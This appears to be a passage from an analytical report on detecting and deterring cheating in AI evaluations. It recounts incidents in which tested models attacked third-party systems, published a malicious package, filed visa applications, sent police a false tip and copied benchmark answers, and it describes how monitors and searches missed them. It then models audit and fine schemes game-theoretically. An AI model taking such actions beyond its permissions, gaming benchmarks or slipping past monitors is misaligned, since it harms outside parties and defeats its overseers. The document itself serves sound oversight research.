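| Google | Irregular | Not stated | Not established |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (late July) | AISI | AISI allowed access on purpose | No |
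| Moonshot AI | Frontier Security | A list of permitted sites included GitHub | No |

Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how much the incidents have in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that sharing a root cause does not make them a single incident.

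The published details suggest two faults. One was a fictional company name that matched a real web address, and the other was an open connection. Irregular says the name affected several customers, and it fits OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7. But the name had nothing to do with the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Those required only the open connection, which all of the misconfiguration cases had in common. An investigator who looked only for runs that used the name would have missed tests that were just as exposed.

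### Why nobody noticed for months

The transcripts recorded the attacks, but nobody had read them looking for attacks. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Later, in August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

Irregular gives several reasons why such incidents are hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Customers typically want results within two or three days. Because the models are supposed to attack something, ordinary monitoring software also flags much of their legitimate work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, and one run in 10,000 contains a real incident, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

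Reading a sample of transcripts would not have helped much either. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search were involved in the three incidents. An auditor picking runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

These difficulties explain why nobody found the attacks by reading. They are a weaker excuse for missing the open connection, which someone could have found by trying to load an outside web page from a test machine. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before offering its services.

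AISI caught the problems in its own tests much faster. Across 122 attempts at two exercises, it found 19 cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to OpenAI, the tests began on 25 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity about an hour later. The comparison with Irregular is not a fair test of monitoring, because AISI knew its machines were online and had reason to watch the traffic, while Irregular and its customers believed theirs were offline. That belief made the models' behaviour more dangerous and gave them less reason to look for it.

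### How Anthropic's first search missed an incident

The same kind of mistake limited Anthropic's first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent to do the searching, and it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's investigation, and found the fourth incident in them.

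A clean result would have been no evidence about those transcripts, however good the search was at recognising an attack, because the search was, in the model's terms, blind to every run in the missing set. Neither repeating the search on the same 141,000 transcripts nor using a better AI reader would have helped. The omission came to light because someone had to assemble the records for a different purpose.

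Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking and records from reinforcement learning. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much better evidence than the first search, mainly because it relied less on Anthropic's beliefs about which tests were online. But finding four known incidents is only weak evidence of how many unknown ones the search might miss. Even a search that missed half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also poor test cases, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

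Using Claude to review transcripts from Claude has another possible weakness. When Anthropic tried its new offline monitors on the incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The wide search did find that case. But if several siblings rationalise their actions in the same way, one monitor could miss all of them. The risk would be greater if training had taught them to hide their reasoning, which exposing reasoning text to reward code might have done.

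"No others of similar severity" also does not rule out lesser cases. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes an October post in which Anthropic says it extended the review to tests where internet access was deliberate. It still found nothing as serious as the hacking incidents, but it did find milder cases when it searched for them. Models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, and one had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police website's spam filter caught the tip, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months after the test.

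METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is some reassurance, but Anthropic's own initial scan missed the fourth incident.

### Keeping a second record

The most direct remedy for logs that miss cheating is a second, independent record. For a test that should be offline, the hosting company could keep a log of network traffic that neither the model nor the testing firm can alter. This log does not need to contain the model's words, because any connection to an outside address means something is wrong.

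Suppose the second record is also blind 10% of the time, independently of the first, and an audit works normally unless both are blind. Both are blind only 1% of the time, so after five clean audits the chance that all the siblings cheat is 0.2%, compared with 1.2% when there is only the first record.

The gain depends on how separate the records are. If the same engineer configures both, or both start from the same list of machines, one mistake can affect both. Suppose a fifth of each record's blind periods come from a shared fault. Both are then blind at the same time 2.7% of the time, and the probability after five clean audits is 0.4%. That is still a large improvement, but the shared fault doubles the remaining risk.

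A second record also doesn't help if nobody connects it to the first. PyPI's own security systems removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone back to the test. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three companies that Claude broke into in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### Comparing logs with traffic and bills

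Reconciliation means checking that two records agree, as an accountant does when comparing a company's books with its bank statements. Suppose a cloud provider bills a developer for 10,000 test runs, but the developer has only 9,400 transcripts. Comparing the two numbers shows that 600 transcripts are missing, which the developer couldn't have learned by reading the other 9,400. The bill doesn't show what happened in those 600 runs, so the developer should count them as unaudited rather than clean.

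Billing data would not have revealed Irregular's open connection, because the transcripts of those runs existed, but network data could have. Anthropic could also have used network data to choose which transcripts to include in its first search, instead of relying on what it believed about each test. Some network data was apparently available, since Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

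Comparing logs with traffic is much harder when a test permits some internet access. When Frontier Security, an American testing firm, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, it blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable so that the test machine could maintain its software. The model used GitHub to copy the benchmark's files and read the answers, as ComplexDiscovery describes. A network log listing only the sites visited would have shown a connection to a permitted site. To recognise the cheating, someone would have needed to see which files the model downloaded.

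Models can make this even harder. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that some of Anthropic's agents used link-shortening services to pass information around restrictions. Such traffic might look harmless in a list of destinations. A model that copies answers from a folder on its own machine creates no outside traffic, so even a perfect network record would miss the kind of cheating the auditor found in model A.

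### Planting violations to test the logs

A developer can test the logs and the audits together by planting violations. In a test that should be offline, a small program on the test machine could try to contact a decoy website owned by the developer. To imitate answer-copying, the program could open a marked file of reference answers. The developer should hide the timing from the people and software that review the logs.

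Suppose the developer plants 30 violations and the audit catches them all. If the true miss rate were m, the chance of catching all 30 would be (1 − m)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 9.5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below roughly 10%. If the audit misses one of the 30, the bound rises to about 15%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 planted violations and no misses.

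This calculation treats the 30 results as independent draws from the conditions that matter, which is hard to arrange. If the developer plants all 30 violations on one afternoon, it learns only whether the logs worked that afternoon. Suppose the logs record no violations on one day in ten. The developer then has a 90% chance of picking a day when they work and missing the fault. If it plants one violation a day for 30 days, and the failures occur independently, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 4%.

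The planted violations also need to cover every path by which a model could cheat. If the developer plants 30 violations, divided equally among five tools, and the audit catches them all, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for any one tool is still 39%, because only six violations tested it. A violation planted among the transcripts that Anthropic searched first would have given no information about the set it left out.

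But some faults can be detected with very few tests. If the logs never record traffic from a particular tool, they will miss even a single violation planted through that tool. If the violation appears, the developer knows that logging for that tool doesn't have this permanent fault. In the earlier example, if the 10% risk were entirely the risk of a permanent fault, finding one planted violation would lower the probability after five clean audits from 1.2% to 0.1%, which is lower than any number of extra audits could bring it.

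Planted violations that are too obvious are also easier to catch than real ones. A connection to a decoy site in the first minute of a test is a poor imitation of an attack that develops over hundreds of steps. Anthropic has also tried its monitors on transcripts of the real incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, while the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two incidents out of three. But these trials bypassed the logging system, so they are not a full test.

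### When a separate system is worth its cost

Some testers have cut off internet access altogether, which is simpler than recording what passes through the connection. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular has done this for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. In October Anthropic did the same for all internal evaluations of its agents, until it is confident that it can control and track them. This makes the tests less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could help them do. Cutting the connection also doesn't reveal cheating inside the test machine.

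The value of a second record depends mostly on how much harm undetected cheating would do. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before and assumes that a finding on any sibling leads the developer to prevent the harm from all five. It leaves out the cost of the audits and records.

| Checks | Chance that all five cheat unnoticed | Expected harm at 4 units per model | Expected harm at 100 units per model |
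|---|---|---|---|
| Five audits, one shared record | 1.1% | 0.22 | 5.5 |
| Ten audits, one shared record | 1.0% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Five audits, second record with a fifth of its blind periods shared | 0.4% | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| Five audits, fully separate second record | 0.2% | 0.04 | 1.0 |

If the harm is 4 units per model, even a fully separate record saves only about 0.18 units. Restricting one sibling was a loss of 1 unit in the earlier example, so the record is worth keeping only if the loss from keeping it is no more than about a fifth of that. At 100 units per model, the record saves about 4.5 units. A second system might not be worthwhile for a chatbot with few tools, but it probably would be for an agent that can attack other companies' networks, especially when a tester has switched off its safeguards.

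A second full set of transcripts takes up a lot of storage and gives thieves another copy of confidential material to steal. A log of connections and data volumes is much smaller and would have been enough to expose Irregular's mistake. One such log can cover every model that runs on the same machines, including later releases, so the developer can spread the cost over more than five siblings.

A developer with a limited budget should first check every connection and plant a few violations on each important path, because these steps cost little and can rule out permanent faults. The developer should next add a separate network record for tests in which a model could do serious damage, because the planted violations could easily miss occasional gaps in the main logs.

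## Does auditing contestants together deter cheating better than auditing them separately?

How well audits deter cheating depends partly on how the organiser chooses which entries to audit. Suppose two developers compete for a contract that goes to whichever model scores higher on a test, and the organiser can audit only a fifth of all entries. It could draw lots for each entry separately (independent audits), or draw once per contest and audit both entries or neither (correlated audits). Under either rule, each developer faces the same 20% risk of an audit and the organiser runs the same number of audits on average, but correlated audits can lead to much less cheating.

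### A contest between two developers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the contract is worth 1. If both developers are honest or both cheat, each wins 50% of the time. If only one cheats, it wins 80% of the time. We assume for now that audits never make mistakes. A developer caught cheating pays a fine of 0.5 and forfeits the contract to its rival, unless the audit has caught the rival too. Cheating here means something the developer chooses to do, such as training on the test questions, because a fine gives only the developer a reason to change.

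Staying honest against an honest rival is worth 0.50. A cheat avoids an audit 80% of the time and then wins 80% of the time, which is worth 0.64, or 0.54 after subtracting the expected fine of 0.10. Cheating therefore gains 0.04 whether contestants are audited together or separately, because auditing an honest rival changes nothing.

An honest developer facing a cheating rival wins the contract if an audit catches the rival, which happens 20% of the time, and otherwise has a 20% chance of winning. Honesty is therefore worth 0.36 under both rules. If both developers cheat and audits are independent, the organiser catches only the rival in 16% of contests and neither developer in 64%. A cheat wins all of the 16% and half of the 64%, so cheating is worth 0.48 minus the expected fine of 0.10, or 0.38. With correlated audits, the organiser never catches the rival alone, so a cheat wins only half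 of the 80% of contests without audits. Cheating is then worth 0.40 minus the same expected fine, or 0.30.

| | Honest rival, either rule | Cheating rival, independent audits | Cheating rival, correlated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cheat | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Gain from cheating | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

With independent audits, cheating pays whatever the rival does, so both developers cheat. With correlated audits, it pays only against a rival that is likely to be honest. If the rival cheats with probability x, a developer is indifferent between cheating and honesty when

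0.04(1 − x) − 0.06x = 0

which gives x = 0.4. If each developer cheats 40% of the time, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one in which both behave alike. There are also two lopsided equilibria in which one developer always cheats and the other never does. Even then, there is one cheat per contest instead of two.

Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank-Order Tournaments*, prove that correlated audits deter more cheating than independent ones on the same budget, if that budget is too small to deter cheating completely. Their model has two contestants who choose only whether to cheat. Cheating raises a contestant's average output, luck also affects the ranking, and one contestant may start with a lead whose size both know. Gilpatric (2011), in *Cheating in contests*, studied two equal contestants who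 choose their effort as well as their cheating. According to Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, he also concluded that correlated audits deter more.

The invented example has the same limit. The table shows how often each developer cheats in the symmetric equilibrium at different audit rates.

| Chance that a developer faces an audit | Independent audits | Correlated audits |
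|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 18% | 100% | 73% |
| 20% | 100% | 40% |
| 22% | 58% | 13% |
| 24% | 0% | 0% |

Correlated audits deter cheating better than separate audits only when the audit rate is between about 17% and 23%. Both kinds need the same rate to stop cheating completely, because that rate depends on whether cheating is worthwhile against an *honest* rival. An organiser is unlikely to know exactly where this range lies, but would lose nothing by using correlated audits, since they cost the same and do at least as well at every rate in this example.

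### Why both cheats have to lose the prize

Let t be the probability that the organiser catches both developers when both cheat. Unless both are caught, one of them gets the contract. Their chances are equal, so each gets it with probability (1 − t)/2. Independent audits catch both 4% of the time and correlated audits 20% of the time, which gives the 0.48 and 0.40 above. Correlated audits therefore have an advantage only because they withhold the contract from both cheats more often.

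If the organiser instead reruns the contest between the same two developers after catching both, each cheat's chance of getting the contract is back to 50% under either rule, and correlated audits have no advantage. This is less of a problem on a long leaderboard, where the prize can pass to an honest third entrant.

Correlated audits also have no advantage if the contract never passes to the runner-up, but that rule would be a mistake because it can make cheating harder to deter. In *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Curry and Mongrain (2009) study the least monitoring needed to deter all cheating among equal contestants who either cheat or don't. A contestant's return from cheating depends on what the others do, so the same rules can support more than one equilibrium. In our example, if the runner-up never inherited the contract, audit rates between 23% and 30% would allow two stable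 outcomes, one with both developers honest and one with both cheating. Letting an honest runner-up inherit removes the cheating outcome at those rates. Curry and Mongrain find that giving the prize to the best contestant who did not cheat makes multiple equilibria less of a problem and reduces the monitoring needed.

A developer can also choose *how much* to cheat. *Optimal Contest Design When Policing Damaging Behavior* (2023) models this choice in a contest where the organiser inspects both contestants or neither. Each inspection gives a noisy estimate of how much a contestant cheated, and the organiser disqualifies anyone whose estimate is over a limit. If only one contestant passes, that contestant wins the prize, and if both fail, nobody wins.

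To test the mechanism, we can replace this model's correlated inspections with independent ones at the same rate and see how the return on a little more cheating changes. Let F be the probability that a contestant fails an inspection. Let h be the rate at which F rises with extra cheating, and g the rate at which the chance of finishing first rises. For two equal contestants, correlated inspections make extra cheating less rewarding when

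h > 2gF

Correlated inspections have two opposing effects. They make passing worth more, because the organiser is also inspecting the rival, who may fail. This mechanism is the same as in the simpler game. They also leave both contestants qualified slightly more often, so finishing first decides the prize more often, and cheating helps a contestant finish first. If the test error and the difference in the contestants' luck are normally distributed with the same spread, the condition holds whenever a contestant has a less than 50% chance of failing an inspection. The mechanism therefore carries over to this richer model, except where the tests are very noisy or failure is very common.

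### Auditing the winner may work better still

Both rules spend half of their audits on losers, who have no contract to forfeit. The organiser could instead wait for the scores and audit only the winner, in 40% of contests. This takes 0.4 audits per contest, the same as before, but cheating now earns less than honesty whatever the rival does. Against an honest rival, a contestant gets 0.32 by cheating and 0.50 by staying honest. Against a cheating rival, it gets 0.40 by cheating and 0.52 by staying honest.

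The organiser can save more by auditing the runner-up before giving it a forfeited contract. Like correlated audits, this prevents a runner-up that cheated from getting the contract, but it needs a second audit only when the winner fails its audit.

| Rule | Cheating at 0.4 audits per contest | Audits per contest needed to make honesty the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | 100% | 0.46 |
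| Correlated audits | 40% | 0.46 |
| Audit the winner | 0% | 0.29 |
| Audit the winner, then the runner-up if the winner fails | 0% | 0.25 |

The economic papers support this ranking. Curry and Mongrain find that monitoring winners more than losers lowers the cost of deterrence, and Stowe and Gilpatric find the same for audits based on final rank or starting position. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) varies the fine instead. In its model of two unequal athletes, fining a cheating winner more than a cheating loser deters doping with fewer tests than equal fines do.

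Auditing only winners has drawbacks for AI leaderboards. Second or fifth place may also attract customers, so a developer could cheat its way to a good position that nobody checks. Winners are a biased sample of a developer's models, so these audits would be a poor way to estimate how common cheating is. Correlated audits are still useful when an organiser cannot delay the prize or wants to know about all the entrants.

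### Leaks and mistakes

If developers know in advance which contests the organiser will audit, they can cheat in all the others, which make up 80% of contests in the example. If audits were independent and each developer knew in advance whether it would be audited, it would also cheat 80% of the time, so a leak removes the whole advantage of correlated audits. Correlated audits are also easier to leak, since anyone who learns that the organiser will audit one entrant knows it will audit them all. The organiser can prevent leaks by collecting logs from every contest and drawing lots only after entries close.

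Missed cheating weakens correlated audits too. Suppose an audit has a sensitivity of 60% and the organiser audits a third of contests, so each cheat has a 20% chance of being caught. If the misses are independent, the organiser catches both of two cheats 12% of the time, compared with 20% for perfect audits with the same individual detection rate. At this detection rate, the equilibrium rate of cheating is 0.08/t, up to a maximum of 100%, where t is the chance of catching both cheats. The rate is therefore 67% with these audits and 40% with perfect ones. If sensitivity is below 40%, correlated audits deter no more cheating than independent ones at the same detection rate.

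Deterrence depends on catching cheats together, and auditing them together is only a way to do that. If both audits missed cheating for the same reason, such as a shared logging fault, t would return to 20% and cheating to 40%. Such a fault would still be undesirable because it can hide a whole family's cheating.

False positives make honesty less attractive, because an honest developer may lose the contract and pay the fine anyway. With perfect sensitivity and an audit rate of 20%, a false-positive rate of 2% raises cheating under correlated audits from 40% to 44%, and a false-positive rate of 10% raises it to 63%. Under independent audits, both developers still always cheat.

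### Unequal contestants

Suppose one developer has the better model. It wins 70% of the time if both behave alike, 91% if only it cheats and 38% if only its rival does. Without audits, the weaker developer gains more by cheating against an honest rival (32 percentage points, compared with 21 for the leader). Against a cheating rival, the leader gains 32 points and the weaker developer 21, because the leader is protecting its lead. This fits Stowe and Gilpatric's finding that the leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, and the trailing contestant has more when they are common.

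At an audit rate of 20%, the leader cheats 83% of the time and the weaker developer 95% of the time if audits are independent. If audits are correlated, the leader never cheats and the weaker developer always does. The average number of cheats per contest falls from about 1.8 to 1, entirely because the leader stops cheating.

The organiser has to audit the weaker developer about 29% of the time to deter it completely, but the leader only 15%, because the leader has more to lose from disqualification. Using different rates takes 0.43 audits per contest, compared with 0.57 if both developers are audited at the same rate. The organiser can still do most of these audits together, by auditing both developers in 15% of contests and the weaker one alone in another 14%.

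Testing can even create a reason to cheat. Berentsen considers a weak athlete who has no chance of winning when there are no tests. If a test might disqualify the favourite, the weak athlete could win and so has some reason to dope. Berentsen assumes that the athletes' test results are independent, so testing can remove the favourite and leave the weak athlete in the contest, even if both doped.

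### Collusion and broken promises

Two developers that share a fixed prize would be better off if both were honest, because cheating adds nothing to the prize and exposes them to fines. In the example, they receive 1.00 together if both are honest, but if both cheat, they receive 0.76 under independent audits and 0.60 under correlated ones. An agreement not to cheat would therefore be worth more to them under correlated audits, but each could still gain 0.04 by secretly breaking it.

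Contestants could also agree on who should win. Stowe and Gilpatric mention a study that found sumo wrestlers throwing matches in return for later favours. Their own model excludes such trades because its contestants meet only once, but developers that meet on many leaderboards could make them. An audit for cheating would find nothing wrong with a developer that deliberately submitted a weaker model. Preventing this depends on how the contest picks its winner. Google Research's *Can algorithms make tournament cheating obsolete?* looks for rules that always give every team a reason to win, but aims only for a relaxed version of the requirement that match-fixing should never benefit the teams involved.

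All the calculations so far also assume that the organiser keeps its promise to audit. *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) studies an auditor who decides after the contest whether testing the winner is worth the cost. Cheating never disappears in this model, because if everyone were honest, the auditor would save money by not testing, and contestants would again gain by cheating.

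The proposed remedy is to ask the loser whether the winner cheated, and to test the winner only if the loser says yes. With suitable rewards and punishments, only a loser who cheated will accuse the winner. That loser cheated and still lost, which suggests that the winner probably cheated too. If the punishment is large enough, this reduces both cheating and the number of tests.

### Larger contests

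The example extends to more contestants if each honest entry gets one lottery ticket and each cheating entry gets four. A lone cheat still beats one honest rival 80% of the time. Wu and Bayer use a similar rule, but in theirs each contestant's effort also affects its share of the prize.

If disqualification is the only punishment, deterring a lone cheat requires an audit rate of 37.5% with two contestants and 67.5% with ten. Ryvkin (2013), in *Contests With Doping*, finds that the minimum testing rate rises with the number of contestants under fairly general conditions, and that even a small additional penalty makes testing more effective, especially in large contests. With our fine of 0.5, the required rate rises from 23% with two contestants to 30% with five, then falls to 5% with a hundred. In a very large contest, even a cheat is unlikely to win, so the fine outweighs the small gain from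 cheating. This assumes the prize stays the same size as the contest grows.

### When one developer enters several siblings

If one developer owns both A and B and they are the only contestants, the developer has no reason to cheat for the prize, because it wins either way. Now suppose A and B compete with two honest outsiders. If nobody cheats, the developer has a 50% chance of winning. If only A cheats, some of A's extra wins come at B's expense, so the developer gains 0.04. A developer that owned only A would gain 0.11.

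The second sibling also protects the developer if an audit catches A cheating, because an honest B is still in the contest and may win the prize. The table shows the developer's expected payoff, after fines, at an audit rate of 20%.

| Which siblings cheat | Fine 0.5, independent | Fine 0.5, correlated | Fine 0.4, independent | Fine 0.4, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
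| Only A | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

With a fine of 0.5, the developer does best if A cheats and B stays honest, whether audits are correlated or separate. Correlated audits don't help here, because auditing B along with A only confirms that B may inherit. With a fine of 0.4, correlated audits reduce the number of cheating siblings from two to one.

The outcome is different if the developer can't make one sibling cheat without the other. Suppose the opportunity to cheat comes from a flawed training task that both models used, and the developer must either fix it for both or leave it in both. With a fine of 0.5, leaving it is worth 0.53 to the developer under independent audits and 0.44 under correlated ones, while fixing it is worth 0.50. Correlated audits therefore give the developer a reason to fix a shared fault, even though they don't deter the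 developer from letting a single model cheat.

The organiser could also disqualify all of a developer's entries if an audit catches one of them cheating. Letting only A cheat would then be worth 0.47 with the higher fine and 0.49 with the lower one, so the developer would do better by being honest in both cases. But an honest B could lose a prize because A cheated. Asking losers to report winners won't help within a family, since the loser's developer also owns the winner.

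An entry can also have more than one owner, as when one company's scaffold runs another company's model. In Wu and Bayer's contest, each team has a contestant and a manager who share the prize, and either may decide whether the team cheats. Their theory predicts that making the manager pay part of the fine reduces cheating when fines are high but can increase it when they are low. In their experiments, sharing a high fine reduced cheating, but sharing a low one did not increase it.

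### When rivals use the same base weights

Rival developers still care which of them wins, even if they build on the same base weights. But they may share an opportunity to cheat, such as memorised test answers that they could remove or keep.

Suppose such a shortcut exists in 10% of contests and comes from the shared base weights. A developer that finds it knows that its rival has it too. Under correlated audits at a 20% rate, the two then play the original game, and each uses the shortcut 40% of the time. Now suppose instead that each developer independently has a 10% chance of finding a shortcut. Even a rival that uses every shortcut it finds is honest 90% of the time. Cheating against that rival gains about 0.03 on average, so a developer with a shortcut always uses it. Correlated audits work better against shared shortcuts because they deter only developers that expect their rivals to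 cheat too.

Deterrence requires the developers to know about the shortcut. A company that has unknowingly inherited memorised answers isn't choosing to cheat, so no audit rule can deter it. The prospect of a fine might still persuade it to check the weights before entering.

### When there is no single prize

Many AI audits don't decide a contest. A regulator might certify every model that meets a standard, so B's failure would not help A. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a similar situation, in which many people make claims for benefits or credit and some may lie. For a given claim, a liar's expected payoff is

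payment − (probability of an audit × penalty)

This formula doesn't include anyone else's audit, so if the probability of being audited stays the same, a liar does equally well whether the auditor selects people together or separately. Correlated audits therefore lose their advantage when contestants aren't competing for a prize.

Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, an auditor does no better by adjusting its audits to the claims that come in. One assumption is that no single person noticeably affects the overall pattern of claims, which doesn't hold for a contest between two developers.

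Suppose the organiser of our two-developer contest follows an adaptive rule, auditing one entry at random in 40% of contests and the other only if the first fails. Each developer then cheats 13% of the time, and the organiser carries out about 0.45 audits per contest. With the same number of correlated audits, cheating falls to 5%. The adaptive rule does worse because a developer facing an honest rival is less likely to be audited under it. Following up on a failed audit may still be the right way to find out whether a sibling has the same fault.

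## Should siblings be penalised for one model's cheating, and how would developers react?

An organiser could penalise siblings by disqualifying all of a developer's entries when one of them cheats, and a regulator could do the same with fines. This increases the penalty for cheating without any extra audits, but it also penalises the developer for models that may be sound and gives it a new reason to hide how its models are related.

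### Two ways to fine a family of four

Suppose one developer owns A, B, C and D. A regulator audits each model independently with a probability of 10%, and an audit always detects cheating. (These numbers are again invented.) Under *individual fines*, the developer pays F for each model that an audit catches. Under *family fines*, it pays F for all four models, or 4F in total, if audits catch at least one.

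If a fault in a shared component makes all four models cheat, individual fines cost the developer 4 × 0.1F = 0.4F on average. Under family fines, the chance that the regulator audits at least one of the four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the expected cost is

4F × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 1.38F

If only A cheats, because of a fault its siblings don't share, the expected cost is 0.1F under individual fines and 0.4F under family fines. Three quarters of that 0.4F comes from fines on models that did nothing wrong.

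Family fines can deter cheating that individual fines don't. Suppose test answers have leaked into training data that all four models use, and the higher scores are worth F to the developer. Leaving the leak in place is profitable under individual fines, where the expected fine is 0.4F, but not under family fines, where it is 1.38F. To match the 1.38F with individual fines, the regulator would have to raise the audit rate to 34% or the fine to 3.44F per model. Family fines can also be defended on grounds of responsibility. A developer that knowingly leaves the leak in place makes one decision that causes four breaches, and fining it only for the model that happened to be audited leaves the other three unpunished.

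Family fines raise the expected fine proportionally more for a fault in only one model than for a shared fault, multiplying it by 4 rather than 3.44. The increase is smaller for shared faults because several audits may catch the same family, but the developer pays the family fine only once.

Whether the higher fines are excessive depends on how F compares with the harm. A common benchmark in the economics of law enforcement is that the expected fine should equal the harm done. If each cheating model does harm h and F is 10h, individual fines meet this benchmark exactly, because the developer expects to pay 4h for a shared fault that does 4h of harm and h for a private fault that does h. Family fines would charge 13.8h and 4h for the same faults. If the law caps F at 3h, however, individual fines are far too low, at 1.2h and 0.3h, while family fines come to about 4.1h and 1.2h, close to the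 harm in both cases. Family fines are therefore easiest to defend when audits are rare and the regulator cannot raise the fine on the guilty model. If it can, a higher individual fine can match the harm without charging the developer for sound models.

Family fines also grow quickly with the size of the family. In a family of 20, a private fault in one model has an expected cost of 2F, which is more than the expected cost of a fault shared by all the models in a family of four. A developer might respond by holding back some models, including useful ones.

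Fining a whole model family for one model's cheating is hardest to justify when the siblings have different owners. Many companies build products on the same open base weights, and one of them may introduce a fault in its own post-training. Fining the others would punish them for something they could neither see nor prevent.

### Auditing the siblings before fining them

The regulator could instead respond to a finding on A by auditing B, C and D, and fine only the models that cheat. If audits are perfect, this deters shared cheating as much as family fines do, because any finding leads to fines on all four cheating models. A developer with a private fault pays only for A. The table compares expected fines under the three rules. In the last two columns, each audit independently misses 40% of cheating, and the follow-up audits include siblings that passed a routine audit.

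| Rule | Shared fault, perfect audits | Private fault, perfect audits | Shared fault, 60% sensitivity | Private fault, 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fines | 0.40F | 0.10F | 0.24F | 0.06F |
| Family fines | 1.38F | 0.40F | 0.88F | 0.24F |
| Individual fines with follow-up audits | 1.38F | 0.10F | 0.62F | 0.06F |

With perfect audits, the follow-up takes about 0.98 extra audits on average when the fault is shared and 0.27 when it is private, on top of the 0.4 routine ones. It takes none when nobody cheats. During the follow-up, the regulator can restrict any sibling whose risk is above the threshold for precautions.

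When audits are imperfect, family fines have an advantage because they also penalise cheating siblings that follow-up audits would miss. But the regulator could offset this advantage by raising F by about 41%. The expected fine for a private fault would then be 0.08F, still only about a third of the amount under family fines. A shared logging failure is a more serious problem for follow-up audits because it could make them all miss the cheating at once.

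### Separating the family on paper

Family fines depend on which models count as siblings, and the developer knows best how its models are related. The expected fine for a fault in all four models falls from 1.38F to 0.76F if the developer persuades the regulator that A and B are unrelated to C and D, and to 0.40F if all four pass as unrelated. A developer that knows its models share a fault would therefore save up to 0.98F by hiding the relationships. It could leave dependencies out of its documentation, release models through different subsidiaries, or stop keeping records of which model came from which.

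Follow-up audits also tempt developers to hide sibling models, because a regulator can't audit a sibling it doesn't know about. Whether siblings face penalties or audits, the developer has a reason to obscure the evidence that everyone else needs to estimate the risk from B. This affects customers too, who don't impose fines but still rely on an honest account of which models are related.

One answer is a separate fine for a false declaration. If lineage tests and document checks expose half of all false declarations, the fine would have to exceed about 1.95F to cancel a saving of 0.98F, assuming the regulator doesn't also collect the fines the developer had avoided. The regulator should not apply this fine to honest mistakes, though, because it is hard to list every dependency.

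The developer could also separate the models in reality. Training a second set of base weights prevents faults in the first from spreading, but it is expensive, since training a base takes much longer than post-training. It also achieves little if both sets go through the same flawed reward code. A developer that trains a second base only because the law defines a family by its base weights may not fix the source of the cheating.

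### Confining the cheating to one expendable model

A developer may benefit from cheating with just one of its models. Suppose an impressive score for A would bring customers to the whole family, and this is worth 0.3F to the developer. Cheating with A is then profitable under individual fines, where its expected cost is 0.1F, but not under family fines, where the expected cost is 0.4F.

Family penalties are most useful against this tactic when they are bans instead of fines. A developer loses little if a regulator bans an experimental model with few customers, and may accept that loss in exchange for the publicity. It has much more to lose if the ban extends to its main product.

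But the developer can get around this by moving A outside the family. If a partner company trains or releases A and the regulator treats A as unrelated, the expected fine is back to 0.1F, while the developer can still advertise A's score as evidence of what its technology can do. To prevent this, the regulator would have to look at who arranged the cheating and who benefited, and the models' shared components may not reveal that.

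If cheating is worth the same amount for each model, family fines don't encourage the developer to limit how many models cheat. The expected fine rises by 0.40F for the first cheating model, 0.36F for the second, 0.32F for the third and 0.29F for the fourth. Because each additional cheating model adds less to the expected fine, a developer that finds it worthwhile for one model to cheat will want all four to cheat.

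### Having nothing left to lose

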